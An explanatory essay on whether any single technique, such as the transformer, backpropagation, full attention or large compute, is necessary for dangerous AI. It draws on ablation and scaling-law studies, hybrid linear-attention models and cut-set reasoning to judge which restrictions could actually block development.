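# Which computing techniques does dangerous AI require, and is there more than one route to it?

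## What would make a technique necessary for dangerous AI?

Some people who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) propose to prevent it by restricting something its builders need, such as powerful chips, very large training runs or research into particular methods. These proposals all assume that builders could not then reach a dangerous system some other way, or at least not soon. Whether that is true depends partly on engineering, since some parts of today's systems have substitutes and others may not, and partly on discoveries that nobody has made yet. The wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence* catalogs a related, old dispute among AI safety researchers over whether general intelligence depends on a few large insights or on many small ones. Blocking one insight could matter a great deal if progress depends on a few large ones, but probably no single improvement is worth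 blocking if progress comes from thousands of small ones.

### How developers build a current system

The leading AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of layers of simple units. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each unit influences the units in the next layer. Developers start with random weights, feed in examples, and compute the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. They then calculate for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and move the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For a weight *w*, a loss *L* and a small step size η, the new weight is *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*. Repeating this over an enormous number of examples is called gradient descent.

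Most language models arrange their units as a transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Many earlier translation networks used recurrence, which means they processed a sentence one word after another. The transformer uses attention, which lets each position in a text draw on every earlier one and give more weight to the relevant ones. Because training no longer has to process the words one at a time, developers can spread the work over many chips at once. Vaswani and colleagues reported better translations after significantly less training time.

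Developers then train the network in stages. In pre-training, the model processes vast amounts of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this stage well because a computer can check the result. Lastly, developers let the finished model use extra computation at run time to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

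The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe of this kind in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its larger model has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, and trained a single model to imitate them all. Users can set how long the model reasons.

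According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training took 90 to 99% of all training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model) when the European Union drafted its AI Act, but developers have since come to rely heavily on the later stages of training.

### What counts as dangerous

Which techniques are necessary depends on where the finish line is. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any one of four criteria:

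- it can cause catastrophic harm directly;
- it can substantially aid the development of systems that cause such harm;
- someone could modify it so that it causes such harm;
- someone could modify it so that it aids the development of such systems.

This puts the line well before superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A model that does AI research well enough to build a harmful successor already counts as dangerous. So if superintelligence required some undiscovered technique but automated AI research did not, that technique would not be necessary for dangerous AI.

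The two criteria about modification move the line earlier still. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways of adding abilities to a trained model, such as teaching it to use a web browser, and found that the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. One group could therefore pay for the expensive part of a route and another could finish it. However, the criteria set no limit on how much work the modification may take, and unlimited retraining could turn almost any large network into almost any other. The criteria need a ceiling on the cost of modification to pick out a definite class of systems.

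Barnett wants governments to stop such systems before anyone trains them, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterward. The routes below are therefore routes to *training* a dangerous system.

### Necessary, sufficient and merely convenient

Here, a technique is a single method used to build an AI system, such as a network design or a training procedure. It is necessary if every feasible way of building a dangerous system includes it. A set of techniques and resources is sufficient if together they are enough to build such a system. Hardly any single technique is sufficient (a transformer with random weights does nothing useful). A technique is convenient if builders like it but could do without it with only modest drawbacks.

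Three capable models handle attention differently, so using its standard form in every layer is a preference rather than a requirement. In standard attention, each position in a text draws on every earlier one, so the computation rises with the square of the text's length. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a large model with standard attention in all 62 layers, which its developers chose after trying a mixed design in an earlier model. The Korean model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has three layers of linear attention, a variant that takes less computation, for every standard one. It handles long texts with about a quarter of the memory and computation of an all-standard design. DeepSeek instead compressed the record of earlier text that attention consults. The evidence is more mixed on whether builders can drop the transformer altogether.

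This reasoning does not work in reverse, because a technique that all three models share may still be unnecessary. All three are neural networks, for instance, and all learned from at least 10 trillion tokens. But companies read each other's papers, buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they might all use a technique because it is the cheapest option so far, even if it is not indispensable. Showing that a technique is necessary requires a reason why a route without it would fail, and a survey of successful products does not provide one.

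### Routes as lists of components

It helps to list what each route needs. The three lists below are invented, and real ones would be much longer.

| Invented route | Components |
|---|---|
| Transformer route | transformer, gradient descent, internet text, large cluster of chips |
| Recurrent route | recurrent network, gradient descent, simulated worlds, large cluster of chips |
| Evolutionary route | evolutionary search, simulated worlds, large cluster of chips |

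Simulated worlds are software environments in which a system learns by trial and error. Evolutionary search makes random changes to many candidate programs and keeps the best. A route needs everything on its list, so removing any one component blocks that route. A component is a bottleneck if every route needs it, and here only the large cluster qualifies.

Without a bottleneck, a regulator has to remove several things at once. Reliability engineers use the term "cut set" for a combination of part failures that brings a whole system down. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out for US nuclear regulators how to trace a system's failure back to failures of its parts. ReliaSoft's *Minimal Cut Sets* gives the usual test for a minimal cut set, which is that removing any element leaves a set that is no longer a cut set. Engineers look for cut sets so they can protect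 the parts in them, but the regulator wants to bring the system down, since the "system" here is the production of dangerous AI. If the routes are sets *R*₁ to *Rₙ*, a set *S* is a cut set when it shares at least one element with every *Rᵢ*.

The minimal cut sets of the invented table include the cluster alone, gradient descent with simulated worlds, the transformer with simulated worlds and, less obviously, the transformer with the recurrent network and evolutionary search. A cut set is minimal if every member is needed, even if another cut set has fewer members. The smallest set is not always the best target, because two components that inspectors can easily detect may be easier to remove than one that anybody can hide.

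These conclusions depend on the lists being complete. Suppose someone finds a fourth route that needs simulated worlds, a new learning rule and a few desktop computers. The cluster would no longer be a bottleneck. Gradient descent plus simulated worlds would still close every route, but only because the new one happens to need simulated worlds. A new route can destroy cut sets but never create them, since any set that closes all four routes also closed the original three. Calling a technique a "bottleneck" is therefore a claim about known routes at acceptable cost, which one can check by going through them, while calling it "necessary" is a claim about all feasible routes, including those nobody has thought of.

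### An invented example with probabilities

We can give each of the three routes a chance of producing a dangerous system within some fixed period: 0.5 for the transformer route, 0.2 for the recurrent route and 0.1 for the evolutionary route. These numbers are invented too. We assume for now that the routes succeed or fail independently and that large clusters remain available. All three then fail with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.64.

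If a government closes the transformer route and no researchers move to the other routes, the chance falls by 0.36, to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. But some of the transformer researchers will move. If their arrival raises the recurrent route to 0.3 and the evolutionary route to 0.2, the chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, so the ban lowers the risk by only 0.20. Closing the large clusters takes the chance to zero however many researchers move, provided that the three listed routes are the only ones. An unlisted route that doesn't need large clusters and has a chance of 0.05 would leave at least 0.05.

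This arithmetic assumes independence, which may not hold. Schematex's *Fault-tree minimal cut sets* gives the example of two redundant pumps that each fail with probability 0.01. The probability that both fail is 0.0001 only if the failures are independent. If the pumps share one power supply, it could be far higher.

With AI, the shared element may be an obstacle that nobody has identified, such as the need for an ability that none of the three routes can produce. Suppose there is an even chance that such an obstacle exists. For the individual chances to stay at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the routes must succeed with probability 1, 0.4 and 0.2 if there is no obstacle. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.5, well below 0.64. Closing the transformer route reduces it to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.26, about the same as before.

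Assuming independence overstated the danger at first, but it can understate the danger once evidence comes in. Suppose the transformer route gets far enough to show that the obstacle does not exist, and the government only then shuts it down. The other two routes now have chances of 0.4 and 0.2, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.52, even if no researchers move to them. A government that relied on the original figure would expect 0.28. The invented numbers make the effect large, but whenever routes share their unknown obstacles, good progress on one is a reason to expect more from the rest.

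### Necessary at what cost, and by when?

Evolution produced human intelligence without transformers, internet text or chips, so probably very few of today's techniques are necessary given unlimited time and resources. It is more useful to ask whether a technique is necessary within a given budget and by a given date, meaning that every route someone could complete within those limits includes it. A larger budget or a later date can only add routes, so the list of necessary techniques can only shrink over time.

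How quickly they might drop off depends on algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A route that needs a thousand times too much compute today would become feasible in a little over six years at the low rate and in under two at the high one. That assumes the neglected route improves as fast as the popular one, which may well be too optimistic.

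A replaceable technique can therefore still save its users years. The standard measure of this benefit is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues, who estimated gains from other researchers' published results, define it as *C′*/*C*, where *C* is the training compute of a model with the technique and *C′* is the compute a model without it would need to do equally well. If a technique lets a model reach a score with 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute) instead of 5 × 10²⁵, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

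One can express such a gain as the time that growing compute budgets would take to match it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, builders who lose a technique with a gain of *g* need ln *g* / ln 4.1 years of budget growth to make up for it, or about 14 months for a gain of 5 and about 20 months for a gain of 10.

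Training models to reason step by step is a real example. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o1, the first model of this type, with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by roughly 9, while the extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute. For a similar pair of Anthropic models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, so lacking the technique could cause anything from no delay to a delay of more than three years. Part of the gain comes from letting the model run longer, so it is not purely a reduction in the training compute needed.

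The measure has other limits as a guide to choosing targets. It depends on the task. In the review by Davidson and colleagues, one method of training models on human feedback had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. The usual tests don't measure gains on dangerous abilities, which are the ones that matter here. The gain can also depend on scale, so Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute instead of a single number. Finally, gains do not simply multiply. When the same researchers combined several improvements, the total gain was 7.9, whereas the product of the separate gains would have been 21.7. Adding up the delays from several bans would therefore overstate their combined effect.

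If a technique is strictly necessary, no amount of extra compute can replace it, so the gain has no finite value. A very large finite gain can have much the same effect in practice. Epoch AI points out that making up for a big enough gain would require a pre-training run for which there is currently not enough data, however many chips the builder owns. The conversion into months also assumes that budgets keep growing. If a government both bans a technique and caps training compute at today's level, builders cannot use more compute to make up for the loss, and the delay lasts until they find a better method or the cap fails.

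## Which parts of today's language models have proved replaceable?

In an ablation, researchers replace a technique in a model with an older one and measure how much more training compute the model needs. Gundlach and colleagues did this for several of the improvements that developers have made to the transformer since 2017. They started from a small transformer of 3.6 million weights with the usual modern parts, changed one part at a time, and trained every version on ordinary web text. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions reached. They also tried several step sizes for each version, because a step size that suits one part can make another look worse than it is.

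The last column below converts each gain into months, on the earlier assumption that compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year.

| Part | Older substitute | Gain of the modern part | Months to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) | GeLU for SwiGLU | 1.17 | 1.3 |
| Position encoding (tells the network the order of the tokens) | sinusoidal for rotary | 1.44 | 3.1 |
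| Normalization (keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range) | after each operation instead of before it | 1.87 | 5.3 |
| Optimizer (turns the calculated slopes into weight changes) | SGD for AdamW | 1.67 | 4.4 |
| Learning-rate schedule (varies the step size during training) | any of three common ones | under 1.05 | under 0.5 |

The gains, which are all below 2, matter more than the names in the second column. A ban on any one of these parts would delay developers by a few months, and the substitutes are already public.

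The real loss of efficiency is probably smaller still. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts at once, the gains measured separately predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but they measured only a 1.33-fold loss (or 2.7-fold when comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves). They compare reverting one part alone to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run far worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. A developer who lost one part would adjust the others, so tests that swap a single part and leave the rest unchanged tend to overstate what a ban would achieve.

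The test was too small to suit mixture of experts, a popular technique in which each layer holds many small networks, the "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. This lets a model have far more weights than it uses at any moment. Gundlach and colleagues used other groups' comparisons to estimate a gain of at most a factor of 2, equivalent to about six months of budget growth.

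### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues got a very different result when they replaced the whole transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that was a standard choice for language before 2017. Its memory is a fixed-size set of numbers, and learned "gates" control what the network stores and forgets.

They trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted the loss to a power law, *L* = 1.9 + *A* · *C*^(−α), where *C* is training compute. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.9, because text can't be predicted with certainty. The exponent α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

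Because the exponents differ, the compute-equivalent gain is a function *f*(*C*): the transformer needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) to match an LSTM trained with compute *C*. Let the loss above the floor be *a* · *C*^(−α) for the old design and *b* · *C*^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two equal gives

*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) · *C*^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents are the same, *C* drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. For the LSTM and the transformer, the exponent 1 − α/β is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the transformer's gain by about 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Reaching the lower loss takes the LSTM roughly a hundred times more compute, so the gain should grow by a factor of about 3.6, and the reported gains grew by a factor of about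 3.7.

By contrast, a transformer with the older, 2017-style parts in the table had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern transformer's. Changing the optimizer also made little difference to the exponent. So the advantage that grows seems to come from the basic design rather than the refinements.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the budgets of real models. At 2017 levels, the transformer's gain over the LSTM would be about 77-fold. At 2023 levels, around 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, it would be 352-fold, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text would add another factor of 3.7. On the same conversion as before, LSTM users would need a little over four years of budget growth to make up the 352-fold difference, and would then only match the transformers of 2023. If these figures are right, the transformer is close to essential for a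 large company, though builders with small budgets would lose much less without it.

The figure of 352 is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The transformers had at most 29 million weights, and their largest run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (on the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token). The 2023 budgets are tens of thousands of times larger, so a small error in an exponent produces a very large error in the result. If the difference between the two exponents is off by 25%, the researchers' estimate of the total gain from all innovations, 3,360-fold, could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curve held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

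The LSTM also had only one layer and no improvements from after 2017, though two layers did worse in Gundlach and colleagues' tests. Training adjusted it over 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer learned from sequences of 128, which may have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They accept that better settings could narrow the gap. Their results show that an old recurrent network falls behind, but leave open whether a newer one would.

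### A recurrent network that keeps up

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) tested the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that still has a fixed-size memory but can process many tokens in parallel during training. The paper compared it with transformers of Meta's 2023 Llama-2 design over 672 training runs. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion weights and were trained on between 2 billion and 2 trillion tokens. The largest run used 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, so these experiments cover the budgets that Gundlach and colleagues could only reach by extrapolation.

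The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, across almost five orders of magnitude. Beck and colleagues suggest that this is because recurrence takes less computation than attention, so the same budget can train a larger network. The saving increases with the length of the text, because the computation for recurrence rises only in proportion to that length. This may also explain part of the disagreement with Gundlach and colleagues, who used sequences of 128 tokens, where attention takes very little computation. Beck and colleagues mostly used sequences of 8,192 tokens.

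Three of the five authors, including Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the original LSTM, are affiliated with NXAI, the company that publishes the xLSTM software. A replication would therefore be useful, although the affiliation doesn't justify dismissing 672 runs. There are also technical reasons for caution. The researchers trained both designs with a recipe taken from an earlier xLSTM model, which could favor the xLSTM. The transformer was dense and used standard attention in every layer, while several leading developers now use designs that need less computation.

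The biggest reservation is that Beck and colleagues compared only the models' loss, not their performance on tasks. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in ordinary text are fairly easy to guess from the last few sentences. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on an exact detail from far back, such as a name or a variable in a program. If a model's loss on those tokens rises by 2, a large amount, its average loss rises by only 0.002. That would be hard to notice on a scaling curve, but a model that loses track of variable names would write poor code.

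### Why a fixed-size memory makes lookup hard

This weakness follows from how such networks store text. In standard attention, the network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a key, a value and a query. The key works like a label and the value like the contents it labels. To process a new token, the network compares that token's query with every earlier key and applies a function called softmax, which turns the comparisons into shares that add up to 1. It then averages the values, weighting each by its share. Softmax exaggerates differences, so a key that matches well can get a share close to 1, and the network then retrieves its value almost intact. However, the network has to keep every key and value and go through them all for each new token.

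Linear attention leaves out the softmax. The output for a query *q* is then the sum of (*q* · *kᵢ*)*vᵢ* over the earlier tokens, and the network can do the multiplications in a different order, adding up the products of keys and values first and applying the query afterward. In the notation of Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, the memory *S* changes with each token and produces an output *o* as follows:

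*Sₜ* = *Sₜ₋₁* + *kₜvₜ*ᵀ,  *oₜ* = *Sₜ*ᵀ*qₜ*.

The memory of a linear attention unit doesn't grow with the length of the text. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that one such unit, with keys and values of length *d*, is equivalent to a recurrent network whose memory holds *d*² + *d* numbers. So linear attention, despite its name, belongs to the same family as the LSTM. For *d* = 128, its memory holds 16,512 numbers, while a standard attention unit of the same size would hold 256 million after a million tokens.

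Suppose, for example, that each key has only two numbers. The network stores value *v*₁ under the key (1, 0) and *v*₂ under (0, 1). These keys don't overlap, so a query of (1, 0) returns exactly *v*₁. If the network then stores *v*₃ under (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns *v*₁ + 0.6*v*₃ instead of *v*₁ alone. At most *d* keys of length *d* can avoid overlapping, and a long document contains many more things to remember than that.

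Several newer designs make better use of the memory without making it larger. Some have the network edit its memory instead of just adding to it. With the "delta rule", the network looks up what it has stored under the new key and subtracts that before writing. In the example, a query of (0.6, 0.8) would then return exactly *v*₃, but a query of (1, 0) would return 0.64*v*₁ − 0.48*v*₂ + 0.6*v*₃, so the older memory is still distorted. Other designs let old entries fade. Gated DeltaNet does both, and Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates. Hatamizadeh and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA added separate controls for erasing and writing. They trained models of 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and got better overall results than with four rival designs, most clearly on finding facts in long texts.

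### Hybrids keep a few full attention layers

Developers have mostly settled on a compromise in which some layers use linear attention and the rest use full attention. The best general evidence comes from *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), which trained 72 models with six kinds of linear attention in different proportions. The proportion had little effect on how well the models predicted text overall, but recall improved greatly with more full attention, particularly when there were fewer than three linear layers for every full one. This fits the arithmetic about average loss, and it suggests that the xLSTM could also have weak recall despite its good loss figures. The study recommends between three and six linear layers per full one, but its models had at most 1.3 billion weights, so the best proportion for a much larger model could be different.

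Larger models have used similar mixtures or ones with a smaller share of full attention. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes the Ring-linear models, which have one full attention layer after every four or seven linear ones. In the developers' tests, linear attention alone did about as well as full attention on most tasks but worse at retrieval, and hybrids reached a lower loss than full attention for the same compute.

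In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the same recipe to train a hybrid with 48 billion weights and a version with full attention in every layer. The hybrid scored better on every evaluation, needed up to 75% less memory for earlier text, and generated text up to six times faster when the input was a million tokens long. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a later study of very small models, notes that three linear layers per full one worked best in the Kimi experiments at equal compute, and that equal numbers of each worked almost as well. Zhang and colleagues were testing Moonshot's own design, but the identical recipes make this a fairer test than most comparisons between released models.

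Moonshot has since used the design at a far larger scale. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model of 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token. SemiAnalysis' article *Kimi K3* (2026) identifies the model's linear layers as Kimi Delta Attention, and arxiviq's summary of the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, says there are three of them for every full-attention layer. Moonshot says that K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beats the other models it tested. Even if that claim is somewhat generous, developers can clearly replace full attention in about three quarters of the layers and still build one of the strongest openly available models. Moonshot also changed how information passes between layers, how the experts work and what data it used. It estimates that the changes together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor,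 so replacing several parts at once need not make a model worse.

Models that combine full and linear attention layers can depend on both kinds. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied Qwen3.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba with three linear layers per full one, and Granite 4.0, from IBM, with four full layers among 40. They gave each model a small dictionary with entries like "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one word. In a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, the ability to answer appeared abruptly at one full attention layer, the twentieth of 32. But removing the first block of linear layers reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.01, even though every full layer was still there.

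They then took the output of the linear block just before that full attention layer while the model was answering a question about one word, and inserted it while the model was answering a question about another. In 99% of cases the model gave the answer to the first question. So the linear layers determine which information to retrieve, and the full attention layer retrieves it.

Zeng and colleagues also moved the corresponding linear blocks from Qwen into Granite, which uses a different kind of linear attention. This restored Granite's accuracy to between 0.92 and 0.94 without changing either model's weights. Because two companies had trained the models separately, this is unusually direct evidence that one kind of linear attention can replace another. The task was narrow, though, with eight dictionary entries and one-word answers.

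### The learning rule

All of these experiments changed the network but kept its learning rule. The rule has two parts, and the evidence about them is very different.

The optimizer is the rule that uses the slopes ∂*L*/∂*w* to update the weights. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight according to that weight's recent history. The simplest substitute is SGD (stochastic gradient descent), which takes a step downhill without this adjustment. SGD needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW in the ablations, and the penalty did not seem to grow with scale. However, Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale a transformer with SGD when they used more than 128 examples per step. Large training runs use far more than that to keep thousands of chips busy, so the penalty in practice may be larger than 1.67 times.

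The other part is backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the slopes. The network processes an example from input to output. The computer then works backward from the loss, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed to it. This backward pass gives the slope for every weight at once and takes only about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

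Without backpropagation, the most obvious way to find out how a weight affects the loss is to change it slightly, run the network again and see whether the loss rises or falls. A model with 7 billion weights would need about 7 billion extra runs for a single update. Changing all the weights at once in a random direction takes only two runs and shows whether the loss rises or falls in that direction. But in a space with *N* dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 1/√*N* with the steepest one, or about 1 part in 84,000 for 7 billion weights. Averaging over many random directions improves the estimate of the steepest direction, but an accurate estimate takes a number of directions comparable to *N*.

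This may be less of a problem for small adjustments to a finished model, where a few directions can account for most of the improvement. But someone has already used backpropagation to train that model, which takes most of the computation. The calculation also assumes that the directions are completely random. A rule that used the network's structure, for example by letting each layer learn from its own local measure of error, could do much better. So the calculation gives a reason to expect crude substitutes to fail at scale, but it does not prove that every substitute would.

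The alternatives to attention have been designed around backpropagation. Hatamizadeh and colleagues devote part of their paper to the backward pass for their new layer, and they arrange the forward calculation into blocks of matrix multiplication, which current AI chips do best. A recurrent layer without these properties would be very slow to train at scale. Replacing attention with these alternatives therefore removes one component from the transformer route but not its dependence on backpropagation and parallel chips.

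### The order in which a model writes

Most language models produce text from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model instead starts with a blank or scrambled passage and improves it over several rounds, often filling in many positions in each. To train one, developers typically hide a random share of a text's tokens and have the network predict them from the rest.

Diffusion became popular for making images before researchers applied it widely to text. It needs a network to make its predictions, and that network can be a transformer. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, made this point to Chris Potts in *Podcast episode* (2022). Rush was not sure that diffusion counted as a different architecture, because Google's image generator, Imagen, was mostly a transformer language model with a diffusion model on top.

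Left-to-right writing is therefore separate from the transformer, and a developer can drop it while keeping gradient descent, the training text and the chips. A rule against systems that "predict the next token" would miss a diffusion model with otherwise identical ingredients. The scaling studies above don't show whether diffusion could match the strongest models in reasoning and programming, since they all trained their models to predict the next token.

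### A wager on the transformer

Rush was discussing diffusion because of a bet with Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard. Frankle bet that a transformer-like model would still hold the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on January 1, 2027, and Rush bet that it would not. Rush had been impressed by S4, an early relative of the recurrent designs described above, and wanted to back researchers who explored new ideas on small budgets.

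With less than three months left, the outcome seems to depend largely on what "transformer-like" means. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market on the same proposition, stood at 64% in favor of the transformer in April 2026. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood higher, at 98% in October 2025, but had only 19 forecasters. One Manifold user reported asking Rush about mixtures of experts and being told, in essence, that they count as transformers if the experts are transformers. Another asked about hybrids such as Jamba and apparently got no answer. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* calls a network a "hybrid Transformer" even though it may consist mostly of linear layers, so common usage probably favors Frankle.

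A ban on the transformer would run into the same problem. Architectures range continuously from models with full attention in every layer, which are clearly transformers, to the xLSTM, which clearly isn't one, and developers could adjust theirs in response to a law's wording.

Rush already expected to lose in 2022, for reasons that had little to do with the transformer's merits. Companies plan very large training runs years ahead, so they avoid risky design changes. Chip makers then build hardware that suits the transformer, which makes every alternative look worse. If he is right, Frankle could win the bet even if a better design existed, so the result would be little evidence that dangerous AI requires the transformer.

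### What the strong systems still share

Developers can likely replace any one of these parts with a modest penalty: the activation function, the position encoding, the placement of normalization, the learning-rate schedule, the mixture of experts, or full attention in most layers. The optimizer is probably replaceable too, though there is some doubt about very large runs. Judged by loss alone, a model with 7 billion weights can do without full attention entirely, but no model as strong as K3 is known to have done so.

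The strong models whose designs are public all still use many layers of adjustable weights, backpropagation, trillions of tokens of training data, large numbers of parallel chips, and at least some layers that can look things up in the earlier text. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the designs of their leading models, so we can't be sure that those models use all of these too.

For two of these shared components, there is a reason beyond their popularity to think a route without them would struggle. Backpropagation avoids random search for better weights, which becomes hopelessly inefficient in large networks, and attention avoids relying on a fixed-size memory, which cannot hold an arbitrarily long text exactly. The case for attention is weaker than it looks, because a programmer or researcher needs only access to the exact text, and a recurrent model could get that by using a search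 tool or rereading a passage, much as people do. So I would not expect a ban on full attention to hold back a determined developer for very long, but I would be very surprised to see a large model trained without backpropagation.

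## Does every route need a large amount of computing power?

Every strong model whose design is public was trained on many parallel chips. Regulators can find chips more easily than ideas. As Barnett notes, a few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and relatively few large data centers hold most of their computing power. If every route to dangerous AI needed a lot of compute, a limit on compute would block them all, including routes nobody has thought of yet.

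### The case that compute is a bottleneck

Language models improve in a regular way as developers add compute. The usual formula, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, take as their starting point, gives the loss as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so a developer who wants a lower loss must enlarge the network or add text, and both take more compute. The exponents are well below 1, so each further reduction takes many times more compute than the last.

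Ho and colleagues fitted a version of this formula to models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the models had improved more from growth in compute than from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues summarize the contributions as about seven orders of magnitude from compute and a little over four from algorithms.

How much a better algorithm helps also depends on the amount of compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, and so did the total gain from the decade's improvements. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements they reviewed made training about 20 times as efficient for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP but 3,360 times as efficient for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so developers limited to small runs missed most of the benefit.

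Such builders would also struggle to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that training on human feedback and training to reason would both have been a waste of time with a model as small as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small tests and then failed in large ones.

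All of this evidence comes from neural networks trained on text by gradient descent, during a period when the leading developers could rely on larger budgets every year. It is a good reason to expect that the transformer route requires a lot of compute. It is much weaker evidence about a route that uses a different way of learning, because the formula or its constants could be different.

### Capabilities get cheaper after someone reaches them

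Even on the transformer route, the first developer to reach a capability usually pays far more than later developers. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Seven years later, training a nanochat model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests cost $73, about 600 times less.

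Byrnes suggests that this could break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better training data, 5 from better learning algorithms, and 2.5 from software that makes fuller use of the chips. He offers this breakdown as plausible but did not check it in detail. Only the better data and learning algorithms reduce the number of operations, which a legal limit would count. Together they reduce it by a factor of 40 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year. GPT-2 was a small model, though, so this example leaves out gains that appear only in larger models.

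### Estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

Published estimates of algorithmic progress are mostly higher than this, and they disagree widely. The lowest of the well-known ones comes from Ho and colleagues, who collected about 231 language models that researchers had tested on the same standard texts. They assumed that better algorithms act like a larger network and more data, by an amount that grows exponentially with the year *Y*:

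*N*_eff = *N* · exp(α′(*Y* − *Y*₀)),  *D*_eff = *D* · exp(β′(*Y* − *Y*₀)).

They substituted these effective quantities for *N* and *D* in the scaling formula and looked for the growth rates that best matched the observed losses. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a roughly 3-fold fall each year. Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, using updated data.

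This method counts some of the gains from larger computing budgets as gains from better algorithms. Byrnes imagines that developers switched to the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets, the method measures a tenfold gain from algorithms, even though no algorithm improved in that period.

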